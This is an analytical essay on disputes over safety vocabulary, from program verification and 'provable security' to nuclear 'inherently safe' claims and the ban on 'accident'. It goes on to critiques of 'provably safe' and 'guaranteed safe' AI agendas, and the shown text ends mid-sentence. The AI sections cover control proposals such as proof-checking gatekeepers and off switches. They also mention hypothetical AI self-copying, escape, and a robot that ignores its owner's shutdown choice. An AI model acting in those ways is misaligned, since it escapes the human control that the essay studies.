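If the verifiers had called their method "machine-checked consistency with a written specification", the worry about a programmer reassured by the message "VERIFIED" would mostly have disappeared. The comparison with mathematical proof would also have lost some of its force, because the word "proof" had partly prompted it. De Millo and colleagues recognised this, and advised verifiers who gave up the comparison to stop using the word. But specifications would have been just as hard to write and maintain, and the paper's discussion of that difficulty has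 lasted best.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer reopened the quarrel nine years later in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that the term is ambiguous. An algorithm is a logical structure, so deduction can prove things about it. But he regards a program as a causal model of such a structure, and deduction cannot establish that a physical machine will behave as expected, since a chip can overheat or a wire can break. He concludes that verification cannot, even in theory, be a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance".

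In his foreword to the VIPER report, Kershaw accepted the point about physical devices. But verification researchers accused Fetzer of misrepresenting their goals. Their letter in *Communications of the ACM*, "Editorial Process Verification", said that program verification does not aim to guarantee correctness absolutely.

Both sides were partly right. Fetzer's argument rules out an unconditional guarantee about a machine, but not a guarantee that assumes the hardware works. The letter may describe what researchers wanted, but VIPER's advertisements had promised a proof about the chip itself. Customers who learn about verification from the people selling it may well believe in the absolute guarantee that researchers disown.

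Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a quick refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. If a specification is so weak that everything satisfies it, one line of logic proves that any real program meets it. Lipton had used the same kind of specification as a warning, and it works better that way, because Fetzer denied that verification could be generally applicable and completely reliable, and one trivial success does not contradict that. Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

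This concession suggests that much of the quarrel was about the name. If researchers had said they were "verifying mathematical models of programs", Fetzer would have had little to object to, though his criticism would still have applied to anyone who sold a machine as "proved".

### "Provable security" in cryptography

Cryptographers have had a similar argument about "provable security", but its critics did not want the research to stop. To prove a protocol secure, cryptographers first describe exactly which messages the parties exchange. They then define what an attacker can do and what would count as success, and assume that some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. Finally, they show how to turn any successful attacker into a method for solving that problem, which means that no such attacker exists if the problem is hard.

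The guarantee can be much weaker than it sounds, even when the proof has no mistakes. Suppose that the hard problem takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps to solve, and that the proof turns an attack of T steps into a solution of 2⁶⁰ × T steps (both figures are invented). Since the solution cannot take fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps,

2⁶⁰ × T ≥ 2¹²⁸, and so T ≥ 2⁶⁸.

The proof rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps, and a rich attacker could exceed that number. Someone who hears that breaking the protocol is "provably as hard as" solving the underlying problem might expect it to take 2¹²⁸ steps, about a billion billion times as many. Cryptographers call this difference a tightness gap.

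Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, review fifteen years of their own criticism of security proofs. They write that there is no such thing as provable security if "proof" has its strict mathematical sense, but they think rejecting the proofs would be wrong. Writing one forces cryptographers to be precise, and a finished proof rules out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on others. When a proof cannot be completed, the obstacle sometimes reveals a weakness in the protocol.

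In "Another Look at 'Provable Security'", Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes prefer to call security proofs in cryptography "arguments". They write that people outside the specialty tend to accept a proved theorem without question, and also expect a proof to be too technical for them to read or challenge. The second reaction differs from the inflated expectations discussed so far, because it means the word "proof" can discourage people from checking the work.

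Bluetooth pairing shows how a proof can fail to describe the product. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points on a curve and use them to compute a shared secret key. Each device also displays a six-digit number, and the owner checks that the two numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this procedure was secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann published an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

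In real devices, the six-digit number depended on each point's x coordinate but not its y coordinate. An attacker between the devices could therefore replace both y coordinates with zero, and the displayed numbers would still match. Each device's random secret number is even half the time, so both are even a quarter of the time. When that happens, both devices end up with a key of zero, which the attacker knows. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object and calculated the six-digit number from all of it. The attack would almost certainly fail against the protocol he analysed, but real devices used a different one.

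This criticism passes the renaming test, because Lindell would have missed the same attack if he had published an "argument" about the same simplified protocol. Koblitz and Menezes's theory suggests that more people might have looked for the flaw if he had avoided the word "proof", but one case is not enough to tell. The word also cannot have influenced the decision by Bluetooth's designers to adopt the protocol, which was already in use when Lindell analysed it.

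Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, defended the rigorous study of security through definitions and proofs against Koblitz and Menezes's first critique in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. But he shares their dislike of the term. In *On the term "provable security"* (2006), he calls it "quite odd and rather inappropriate" and argues that the adjective adds nothing. He says cryptographers should call a system secure if they can establish that it is secure under a given definition, and otherwise call its security a conjecture. In his view, "provably secure" wrongly suggests that a scientist may also claim security without being able to establish it. When a correspondent complained that a journal's editors had changed "provably secure" to "probably secure", Goldreich sided with the editors.

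So both sides reject the name, for nearly opposite reasons. Koblitz and Menezes think "provable" conveys too much certainty to outsiders, while Goldreich thinks it gives specialists no information. Both sides value the proofs, though they disagree about how much to trust them. Similarly, a critic of the name "provably safe AI" could still think the research deserves more money.

Goldreich's reasoning doesn't fully apply to a research agenda, though. "Provably" may be redundant in a claim about a finished system, but in the name of a research goal it indicates which method the researchers intend to use.

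### seL4 and the exceptions to its proof

Cohn was content for engineers to keep using the word "verified", but she asked anyone who used it to state which features the proof left out, how detailed the models were, and what the proof assumed about the system's starting state and normal operation. The developers of seL4 do much of this in the list of conditions they publish with their proofs. A company considering seL4 can therefore read about the exceptions before it starts, whereas Teknis apparently learned about the gaps in VIPER's proof after a year and a half of work.

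A list of exceptions might not have kept VIPER's sellers out of trouble, because an honest one would have had to include the gate-level design and the comparison between the block model and the top level, which were most of what the advertisement promised. seL4's developers had finished a proof about the program itself, so they could be candid about its limits and still have something impressive to advertise.

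Publishing the exceptions doesn't prevent every misunderstanding either. Andronick still had to warn seL4's users against reading too much into "verified".

### Effects on funding, use and reputation

These four cases are among the best known in computing, partly because people argued about them or admired them, so they are not a representative sample. They leave out products whose sellers exaggerated a proof without anyone noticing, and careful projects that failed without attracting attention. The cases also differ in the quality of the work, the decade and the market. They cannot show how often strong words cause trouble, or that qualified words prevent it.

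The claims about funding come mostly from people who took part. According to Bill, speakers at a 2021 discussion with De Millo and Lipton said the pair's paper had reduced funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field. A verification researcher wrote in the comments that many people had lost their jobs because of it. Bill suggested the paper might have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who believed verification could not progress would stop working on it.

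The paper's authors and its opponents agree on this, but neither side gives figures, and each has a reason to believe it. It makes the authors look influential and helps their opponents explain the field's slow progress. Some governments kept funding verification. RSRE began its work on hardware in 1983, and NASA and DARPA both supported Brock and Hunt's report. If the paper did reduce funding in American universities, the likely cause was its claim that verification was bound to fail, which was an attack on the work rather than the name.

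The effect on use is clearest for VIPER, because a customer threatened to sue and a manufacturer scaled back its commitment after learning that the proof was incomplete. But the chip was simple and lacked ordinary features, so it might have sold poorly anyway. In cryptography, "provable security" remains the standard term despite prominent researchers' objections, and Koblitz and Menezes use it in their own title. Critics can evidently win part of an argument about a word without changing what people call the work. DARPA's HACMS programme used seL4 in some of its vehicles, but probably more because the proofs existed than because claims about them were carefully worded.

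VIPER's technical critics did not turn against formal verification. Brock and Hunt praised the groups at RSRE and Cambridge for taking on a formidable task, and said they were optimistic about verifying hardware. Cohn called her remarks cautious rather than pessimistic. Critics of verification have also been criticized. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, recounts that the computer scientist Harry Lewis included the 1979 paper in a book of classic papers even though a colleague accused it of polemical overreach during the selection.

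## Past disputes over "inherently safe" and "accident" in safety engineering

Safety professions have tried to reform their own vocabulary, whereas critics of "proved" and "verified" mostly objected to other people's claims. Nuclear engineers restricted the use of "inherently safe", chemical engineers settled on the more modest "inherently safer", and doctors and road safety officials campaigned against "accident".

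### "Inherently safe" reactors

In the 1980s, reactor designers proposed many plants that would depend less on powered safety equipment. The industry described these designs with terms like "inherent" and "passive" safety, usually without defining them and sometimes with conflicting definitions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called a meeting in Sweden in 1988 to discuss these terms, and this eventually led to the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (TECDOC-626, 1991). Its contributors came from reactor builders, electricity companies, national laboratories and ministries, so the industry was largely correcting its own vocabulary. They wanted engineers to understand one another, and they hoped that more credible language would help the public accept nuclear power.

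The guidance separates three ideas that a newcomer could easily confuse:

- An inherent safety characteristic eliminates a specified hazard through the choice of materials and design. A plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong.
- A passive component needs no external input, such as electric power or a signal, to do its job. It relies on natural laws, the properties of materials or stored energy, but it can still break, and somebody can still sabotage it.
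- A component is fail-safe with respect to a particular failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. Control rods that hang from electromagnets are fail-safe against a power cut, because they drop into the reactor and stop the chain reaction. They are not fail-safe against a bent guide channel.

By this definition inherent safety is absolute, since a hazard that isn't there cannot cause harm. But a reactor contains several hazards, including radioactive fission products, the heat they give off after shutdown, and the possibility of a runaway chain reaction. An inherently safe reactor would have to lack all of them, which the IAEA's consultants thought impossible at any practical size. They advised against calling a whole plant or reactor "inherently safe", but accepted the phrase when it referred to a particular hazard that the design had removed.

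The IAEA's consultants required each definition to match the public's common-sense understanding of the word. In AI safety, by contrast, the technical sense of "guaranteed" differs from the everyday one. The consultants kept the absolute meaning of "inherently safe" and accepted that no practical reactor could be described that way. A definition failed their "sanity test" if it would have let someone describe Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe before the accidents there.

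They were less strict about "passive". An early draft excluded moving parts but needed a list of exceptions, and some members objected to including check valves, which let fluid flow only one way, because they doubted the valves were reliable enough. The group decided that the word should describe how a device works, not how well it works. Its final scheme has four grades of passivity, and the lowest includes systems that need a battery-powered signal to start them. The guidance warns that "passive" connotes superior performance, which designers must justify, but lay readers who see the word in a brochure won't have read that warning.

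The consultants believed that many of these terms could mislead non-experts, but they cited no study of how non-experts understood them. Their two references were a book on chemical plants and a 1961 safety evaluation of a nuclear-powered ship.

### A reactor company's claims and its critics

The unqualified phrase is still used despite the IAEA's guidance. *Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program*, a web page from the American reactor company X-energy, describes the company's Xe-100 design as "meltdown-proof, and intrinsically safe". The IAEA treats "intrinsic" as a synonym for "inherent", so "intrinsically safe" is the kind of claim it advised against. "Meltdown-proof" is closer to what it recommended, because it names a hazard, and engineers can investigate whether the fuel could ever melt.

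Elsewhere on its website, X-energy follows its claim of intrinsic safety by saying that operators control only four variables, which drastically reduces their opportunities for error. In the IAEA's vocabulary, this is simplification, because operators can still make errors. The company also says the reactor's helium is at 7 megapascals, about seventy times atmospheric pressure, and the IAEA lists high pressure as an inherent hazard.

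American officials have been more careful with X-energy's claims. The US Department of Energy has backed the company's Xe-100 reactor with public money, but it titled a 2021 article *X-energy is Developing a Pebble Bed Reactor That They Say Can't Melt Down*. The words "They Say" attribute the claim to the company, so the department could publicise it without vouching for it.

On 9 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a construction permit for four Xe-100 reactors beside a Dow chemical plant in Texas (Patel, 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*). Lyman (2026) called the approval "reckless" in a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*. Lyman objects that the reactors have no containment, the strong structure that surrounds most power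 reactors to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

This objection passes the renaming test, because X-energy could delete "intrinsically safe" from its website without changing whether the reactors need a containment. That depends on how well their fuel retains radioactive material when something goes wrong. In this case, the phrase is still in use despite official advice against it, and the public dispute is about engineering, but one company's marketing and one critic's statement don't represent the whole industry.

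### "Inherently safer" chemical plants

Trevor Kletz, a British specialist in chemical plant safety, wrote the book that the IAEA's consultants cited. He argued that engineers should remove hazards where they can instead of adding equipment to guard against them. The consultants called his book compelling and based their account of inherent safety on it, although they noted that he never explicitly defined the term. The book's subtitle, "Notes on Inherently Safer and Simpler Plants", uses the comparative, and "inherently safer design" became the usual name for the approach in the chemical industry.

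A hypothetical factory shows what engineers commit themselves to when they call a design "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe". Suppose the factory uses 600 tonnes of chlorine a year, delivered in monthly loads of 50 tonnes and stored in a large tank. One engineer proposes better leak detectors and a second shut-off valve. Another proposes replacing the tank with one-tonne cylinders and never keeping more than two on site.

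Both proposals could make the factory safer, but only the second makes it inherently safer. The detectors and valve might fail, and then all 50 tonnes of chlorine could escape. With the cylinders, at most two tonnes could escape, whatever fails.

With cylinders, though, workers would have to make 600 connections a year instead of 12, which gives them fifty times as many chances to cause a small leak. The second engineer can therefore say that cylinders are inherently safer than the tank against a large release, but not that they are safer in every way. To make an honest comparison, the engineer has to name the alternative and the hazard, and show that the improvement comes from having less of the hazard. A process that used no chlorine would be inherently safe against a chlorine leak, in the IAEA's absolute sense.

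The weakness of "inherently safer", compared with "inherently safe", is that it sets no minimum standard. Two tonnes of chlorine can still kill people, and a plant can be inherently safer than a terrible one without being acceptable to its neighbours.

Kletz's readers adopted a phrase along with a design method, which may be why it caused less trouble than a campaign to abolish an old word. The IAEA's consultants reported in 1991 that his concepts were gaining wide acceptance in the chemical industry, but they gave no figures for how many plants had changed, for example by using smaller tanks.

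### The BMJ's ban on "accident"

Bijur (1995), in *What's in a name?*, an opinion article in the journal *Injury Prevention*, noted that American public health and medical writers had increasingly replaced "accident" with "injury" over the previous decade. The US highway safety agency then banned its employees from using "accident" in official communication, arguing that the word suggested crashes were outside human control.

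In June 2001 the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) announced its own ban on the word "accident" in an editorial by Davis and Pless (2001), *Accidents are not unpredictable*. They argued that most injuries are predictable and preventable, but that people often take "accident" to mean an unavoidable chance event or act of God. They hoped that correct terminology would make people more aware of this, and that this awareness, together with prevention work, would reduce injuries.

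Editors could make exceptions to the ban at their discretion, and authors could keep the word when they referred to an official disease classification that contained it. The editorial also conceded that some events, such as earthquakes and lightning strikes, may seem to be bad luck, but added that people can sometimes avoid dangerous places at times of risk.

Two weeks later, the journal acknowledged in *Politically correct—or just plain kooky?* (2001) that many readers had berated it online for political correctness. Pless recalled in BMJ's *NYPD joins in banning the A word* (2013) that many editors had neglected the ban.

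### What people understand by "accident"

The editorial gave no data on how people understood the word, although a survey was available. Girasek's *How members of the public interpret the word accident* (1999) reported telephone interviews with 943 American adults. When they heard "accident", 83% usually thought that the event could have been prevented, and only 26% thought that fate had controlled it. Davis and Pless cited this study for a warning about blame, but did not mention that most respondents already believed accidents were preventable, which was the belief the ban was meant to promote.

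The survey did support the campaigners on one point, because 71% of respondents thought accidents could not be predicted. Girasek suggests that the public and the experts were thinking on different scales. Epidemiologists can estimate how likely an injury is in a large population but cannot identify who will be injured. Both groups can be right because they mean different things by "predictable".

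The survey has weaknesses. Its response rate was only 35%, and many people will say yes if an interviewer asks whether accidents can be prevented, even if they seldom think so when reading the news. People with no college education were also two to three times as likely as those with graduate degrees to associate "accident" with fate, so the campaigners may have been right about some readers, which an average would not show.

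Better evidence comes from studies that changed only the word. Girasek describes an earlier national survey of 404 American parents in which 87% agreed that most accidents are preventable, and it made no difference whether the question used "accident" or "injury". *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?* (Girasek, 2023) reviewed eleven studies from seven countries. Majorities of 56% to 89% thought such events were preventable, and the two studies that swapped the words found no difference. The review concludes that campaigners' concerns rest "more upon conviction than evidence". Girasek has taken part in this argument for decades and is not neutral, but campaigners would need a study with the opposite result to rebut her.

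These null results are unsurprising for such a familiar subject. But wording can matter, since the way crash reports were written affected readers' judgements in the experiment by Goddard, Ralph and colleagues.

Another study, *'It was a freak accident'*, examined 250 American news stories that contained that phrase and found that fewer than 10% had a clear message about prevention. The study had no comparison group of stories without the phrase, and most of its stories were about professional athletes, so it cannot show that the phrase led reporters to leave out prevention advice. A reporter who thinks nothing could have been done may both choose the phrase and omit the advice.

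Girasek's warning about blame deserves more attention than the complaints about political correctness. Her respondents most strongly took "accident" to mean that nobody had done it on purpose, so telling a bereaved parent that a drowning was no accident may sound like an accusation. She also cites research suggesting that people are less willing to pay for government safety programmes when victims could have protected themselves. If so, a campaign that persuades the public that injuries are preventable could weaken support for such programmes.

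### Usage after the ban

As a baseline for judging the ban, Davis and Pless reported that 101 BMJ articles used "accident" in the title or abstract from January 1996 to December 2000. Zielinski (2022), in *WHO*, a message to an online health forum, counted 82 such papers since January 2002 and called the ban "a complete failure".

The two counts together suggest that the ban had some effect, even though some uses still appeared in print. The first count averages about 20 articles a year, and the second, which covers nearly 21 years, averages about 4, a fall of roughly 80%. The size of the fall is uncertain because the searches may have used different methods and the journal may have published fewer papers on injuries in the later period.

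The ban may not have caused all of the fall, because usage was already changing. BMJ's *Injury v. Accident* (2010), a blog post using Google's counts of phrases in digitised books, found that "injury prevention" overtook "accident prevention" in 1994, seven years before the editorial. British authors were slower to change. BMJ's *Injury v. Accident* (2011), a reply with data up to 2008, found that "accident prevention" was still declining.

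Some institutions followed the BMJ. After a reader complained about a report on a school bus crash, the Canadian Medical Association's journal promised not to call preventable events "accidents", according to Shepherd and Sibbald's exchange of letters. Zielinski observes that the World Health Organization now appears to use only "road traffic crashes" and "road traffic injuries". But British hospitals still have "accident and emergency" departments, and in *An accident?*, a reader's response to a later BMJ editorial, Bruggen was sorry that the editorial used the word so often.

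It is harder to tell whether anyone became safer. Mother Jones' sceptical column *"Crash" vs. "Accident" Doesn't Seem Like It Matters Very Much* (2015) pointed out that Americans had investigated collisions, redesigned junctions and passed drunk-driving laws while calling these events accidents. This is a good argument against the claim that the word made prevention impossible. Prevention might still have gone faster under another name, but nobody has shown that it would have.

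The closest link between the word "accident" and official practice comes from New York. After a truck driver killed a cyclist there and left the scene, a police spokesman told a newspaper, "There's no criminality. That's why they call it an accident." Families of crash victims campaigned for reform, and in 2013 the police replaced "accident" with "collision" and planned to rename their Accident Investigation Squad to match. They also ordered the squad, which had responded only when a victim was dead or likely to die, to respond to critical injuries as well. These orders could have helped injured people without the new name, which would not by itself have sent investigators to any more crashes.

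The campaign against the word "accident" continues in a flyer from California's transport department, Caltrans (2025), which says that people typically understand an accident to be unpredictable and therefore unavoidable. Girasek's survey supports "unpredictable" but contradicts "unavoidable", since most of her respondents thought accidents could be prevented. The belief that the word misleads the public has persisted for decades with little support from studies of the public. Critics of AI safety names could make the same mistake if they assume that "guaranteed" misleads officials without asking any officials.

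### Definitions, comparatives and bans

An official definition affects only those who read it or have to obey it. The IAEA's guidance did not bind reactor companies, but California could threaten Tesla's licences over "Autopilot". No authority has similar power over the names of AI safety agendas, so the effect of defining "guaranteed safe" would depend on whether researchers chose to follow the definition and funders chose to ask about it.

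The IAEA's consultants considered leaving the most misleading terms out of their guidance, but kept them because people would use the words anyway and a definition might at least limit the misuse. They tried to retire "walkaway safe", which could suggest that staff may leave the plant after an incident, and recommended stating a "grace period" instead, meaning how long the plant stays safe without human intervention. Calculating a grace period requires specifying which accidents it covers and how much radiation may escape. A conditional guarantee for an AI system requires similar information, so publishing the bound with its assumptions would give readers a specific claim in place of the label "guaranteed safe".

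Calling a design "safer" requires less information than calling it "safe", but it requires a baseline. The consultants considered "fault-tolerant" meaningless as a description of one design and valid only in a comparison of two. Engineers with a drawing of a chlorine tank can easily make such a comparison. It is harder for researchers who have not yet built anything, and readers of an agenda called "safer AI" could ask which system it was safer than. The researchers could compare methods instead, for example by promising stronger assurance than testing alone can give. Funders could check that promise without expecting perfection.

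Banning a word works best when someone controls the text and a good substitute exists. The BMJ's editors controlled what the journal printed, and "crash" can replace "accident" when writing about cars. But Davis and Pless could not find a general term for all the events that injure people or nearly do. They considered "mishaps" and "incidents", found faults in both, and half-seriously suggested "injidents". Banning "guaranteed" from AI safety would raise a similar problem, because no common word means "with a proved limit on the chance of failure, if the model is right".

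None of these remedies can correct a false statement about the work. If the sellers of the VIPER chip had followed an official definition of "verified", they would have had to withdraw their claim or finish the proof.

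## Reactions to "provably safe" and "guaranteed safe" AI

Researchers who talk about "provably safe" or "guaranteed safe" AI are mostly describing systems that nobody has built, so their critics argue about plans and definitions. VIPER, by contrast, was a chip that customers could already order when its sellers exaggerated a proof about it. Many of the critics of "provably safe" and "guaranteed safe" AI work on AI safety or formal verification, and advocates have answered them in detail. These exchanges are good evidence of what specialists object to, but not of how officials or the public understand the names.

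### Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote about guarantees years before "guaranteed safe AI" became the name of a research agenda. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) called for AI that is robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". They wrote that AI systems must do what people want them to do.

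By January 2017, Russell was using the phrase "provably beneficial AI". The Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit that works on AI risks, published slides in which he set out a "desired theorem" that the human is provably better off with the robot. He planned to assume at first that the robot could solve a formal problem arbitrarily well, and then move the theory "gradually towards reality".

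Researchers have proved a theorem of this kind for one simple case, which Russell presented in later slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019). A robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether its owner would like the result. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for the owner to decide whether to let it act or switch it off. Suppose, with invented figures, that the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 30% chance of costing 20. The average results for the owner are:

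- if the robot acts: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- if it switches itself off: 0
- if it waits: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is best, because the owner allows the action only when it is good. The owner is also better off with this robot than without it, so Russell can call it "provably beneficial". But the calculation assumes the owner always chooses correctly. An owner who chose wrongly half the time would gain only 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.5 from a robot that waited, and would do better with one that ignored them.

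Russell explains what he means by "provably" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He hopes for a theorem that a machine's behaviour will, with very high probability, be very close in value to the best that any machine with the same abilities could achieve. This allows for a small chance of failure and for behaviour that is slightly worse than ideal. He adds that researchers are a long way from proving any such thing about a really intelligent machine in the real world. When the UN's AI for Good programme reported on a talk he gave in 2020, it made the phrase into a question, *Is ‘provably beneficial’ AI possible?*

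Russell (2024) went further in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, calling provably beneficial systems "the only option". He said that if researchers did their job right, they would not need any testing, because the systems would be safe by construction. This recalls the fear, in the 1979 dispute over program verification, that proofs would lead people to drop other safeguards. But Russell also suggested requiring a detector for dangerous behaviour and an off switch as a backup.

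In the same talk he said that nobody can reasonably demand a proof that a system is "safe", because the word is too general and its meaning depends on context and culture. He would instead make developers prove that their systems will not cross specific red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. He also objected to the phrase "making AI safe" and would rather researchers thought about how to "make safe AI", because he thinks the first phrase leads them to accept whatever systems companies build and try to fix them afterwards.

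### "Provably safe" and "provably compliant"

The phrase "provably safe" had critics before it became the name of an agenda. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could build a provably safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One of his reasons was that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories.

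Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, turned the phrase into a plan. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher. They call their paper a manifesto, and its subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI". The plan has three steps:

1. AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. AI systems turn these into software that carries a proof that it meets a written specification.
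3. Computer chips, drones, DNA synthesisers and other machines check the proof, and refuse to run software that lacks one.

People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the software, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of code. He also described a small demonstration in which his team trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to extract its learned method as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

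The 2023 paper has "provably safe" in its title, but its technical terms are about compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro define a "provably compliant system" as one that provably meets certain formal specifications, and such a system can still be dangerous if the specifications are bad. Calling the agenda "provably compliant systems" would have matched the definition and led readers to ask what the systems were complying with.

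They admit that nobody yet knows how to specify a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct", and suggest starting with easier ones, such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. But they also make very strong claims, including that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must require it to prove that it obeys those rules. Criticism of that claim would apply even if the paper had a more modest title.

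### Laws based on proof

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted governments to require proof of safety. They compared this to drug regulation, in which a company has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell a medicine. AI developers would have to prove that potentially harmful systems met agreed standards, and makers of powerful hardware would have to ensure that it ran only software with such a proof.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed a legal ban on any AGI "without provable safety bounds, without quantitative safety bounds at least". "Quantitative" is a weaker requirement than "provable", and the difference would matter a great deal to a company that had to obey the law. A quantitative bound can come from testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, which suggests that it fails less than once per million miles in similar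 conditions. For 95% confidence, it would have to cover about three million miles without failing. A provable bound would require a mathematical model of the roads and a proof about the car's behaviour in that model.

The comparison with drugs has a similar problem. Tegmark says he means "provable" in the strong sense that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not in the weak sense of persuading a judge. Yet drug companies persuade the FDA's experts with evidence from clinical trials, which is much closer to the weak sense. A legislator convinced by the comparison could write a law that requires trial results, while its advocates expected proofs.

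### "Guaranteed safe" and its levels

In 2024, Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, brought several research agendas together under the name "guaranteed safe AI". They credit the paper partly to the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, where four of them realised how similar their plans were. They list seven earlier proposals as central examples of the approach.

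A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces the quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model. They grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
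| Safety specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: a complete account of everything humans might want |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 7: testing that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proved bound with a proof that people can read |

The word "guaranteed" doesn't show how the verifier's upper levels differ. At level 7, nobody can say how much is left to check after a week of testing. Level 8 adds a way to calculate this. At level 9, the true probability of failure is no higher than the verifier's figure, provided the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require level 8 or higher.

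Their examples also vary greatly in difficulty. One is an AI that translates software between programming languages and must show that the new program does the same thing as the old one, which is a hard but well-defined problem in computer science. Another is an AI that designs geoengineering projects that verifiably stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. This would need a model of the whole climate and an agreed definition of ecological health.

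Dalrymple and colleagues also make a stronger claim in the paper's abstract than in its conclusion. In the abstract, they say they will argue for the "necessity" of guaranteed safe AI and the inadequacy of the main alternatives. In the conclusion, they say that it "may be necessary" and that it belongs in a portfolio with testing and other methods.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

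Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular tool for testing software, and Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for his comments on their paper. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. He argued that a proof about a world model doesn't solve the safety problem because "you've just moved it around a bit", and developers still have to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

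Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, replied to this objection in early 2025. She argued that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious enough to include everything that could happen. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45.

Her reply is sound, but cautious assumptions can make a system less useful. Suppose a delivery robot takes one second to stop. If its model caps people's speed at 2 metres per second, the robot needs to allow about 2 metres for their movement, but the proof won't cover someone who is running. If the cap is 13 metres per second, faster than any sprinter has run, the proof covers everybody. But the robot then has to stop whenever anyone is within 13 metres, so it couldn't travel down a busy pavement.

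Hatfield-Dodds made much the same point in reply to Ammann, calling it risible to claim that researchers could build models broad enough to be safe and still precise enough to prove anything useful. They disagree about how many real tasks allow for such a model, and neither has measured this.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to someone who trusts testing alone, but it doesn't help a company that has written down its assumptions and found that half are guesses.

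In a detailed 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove what an AI's actions will do. Omohundro answered that current physics covers everything in ordinary human experience. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise think future revisions to physics are unlikely to matter for today's AI systems, which answers Goertzel's worry. But they acknowledge that models derived from basic physics would take immense amounts of computing. For example, nobody can use particle physics equations to calculate how a patient will react to a drug.

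### Claims that changed under criticism

Hatfield-Dodds also said that even small AI models, with a few billion parameters, are far too large for verification tools. Omohundro agreed that proving things about the networks behind today's chatbots probably isn't practical. He said this was why he and Tegmark wanted a "gatekeeper" to check such a network's output instead. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who promises to prove a chatbot safe, but it mostly doesn't apply to Omohundro and Tegmark's plan.

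Hatfield-Dodds's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's ideas about DNA was more accurate. They had imagined AI systems that would not make biological designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". He said that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Omohundro replied that they had not proposed an automatic way to judge which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This proposal is sensible and engineers could start on it now, but it is much weaker than the claim in the 2023 paper. The proof would show that the machine makes only what is on the list, while the safety of the sequences would depend on the board's judgement. Critics who accuse researchers of making strong claims and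 defending weak ones could fairly cite this exchange, although Omohundro may simply have expressed the original idea badly.

In his reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained of a similar shift across the field. He said that advocates talk about simple, well-understood settings when they want to show that guarantees are feasible, and about powerful near-future AI when they want to show that guarantees are needed. He conceded that different people often make the two arguments. The examples of software translation and climate control do come from a single paper, but it presents them as a range of possible uses and discusses how hard the specifications are.

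### Whether a guarantee means zero risk

Dickson argued that advocates hope to prove failure rates of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who ask for a known limit on the probability of failure. He also defended the ambitious name, saying that a clearly defined goal of "guaranteed safe AI" would help researchers assess current methods even if they never fully reached it.

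Dickson answered that only near-certainty would help much against the most serious threats, because a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is useless as a safeguard, and human or AI adversaries will look for the cases in which it fails.

Martinez Suñe is right about the definition. In ARIA's original thesis, Dalrymple gives an example of a specification for an AI controller:

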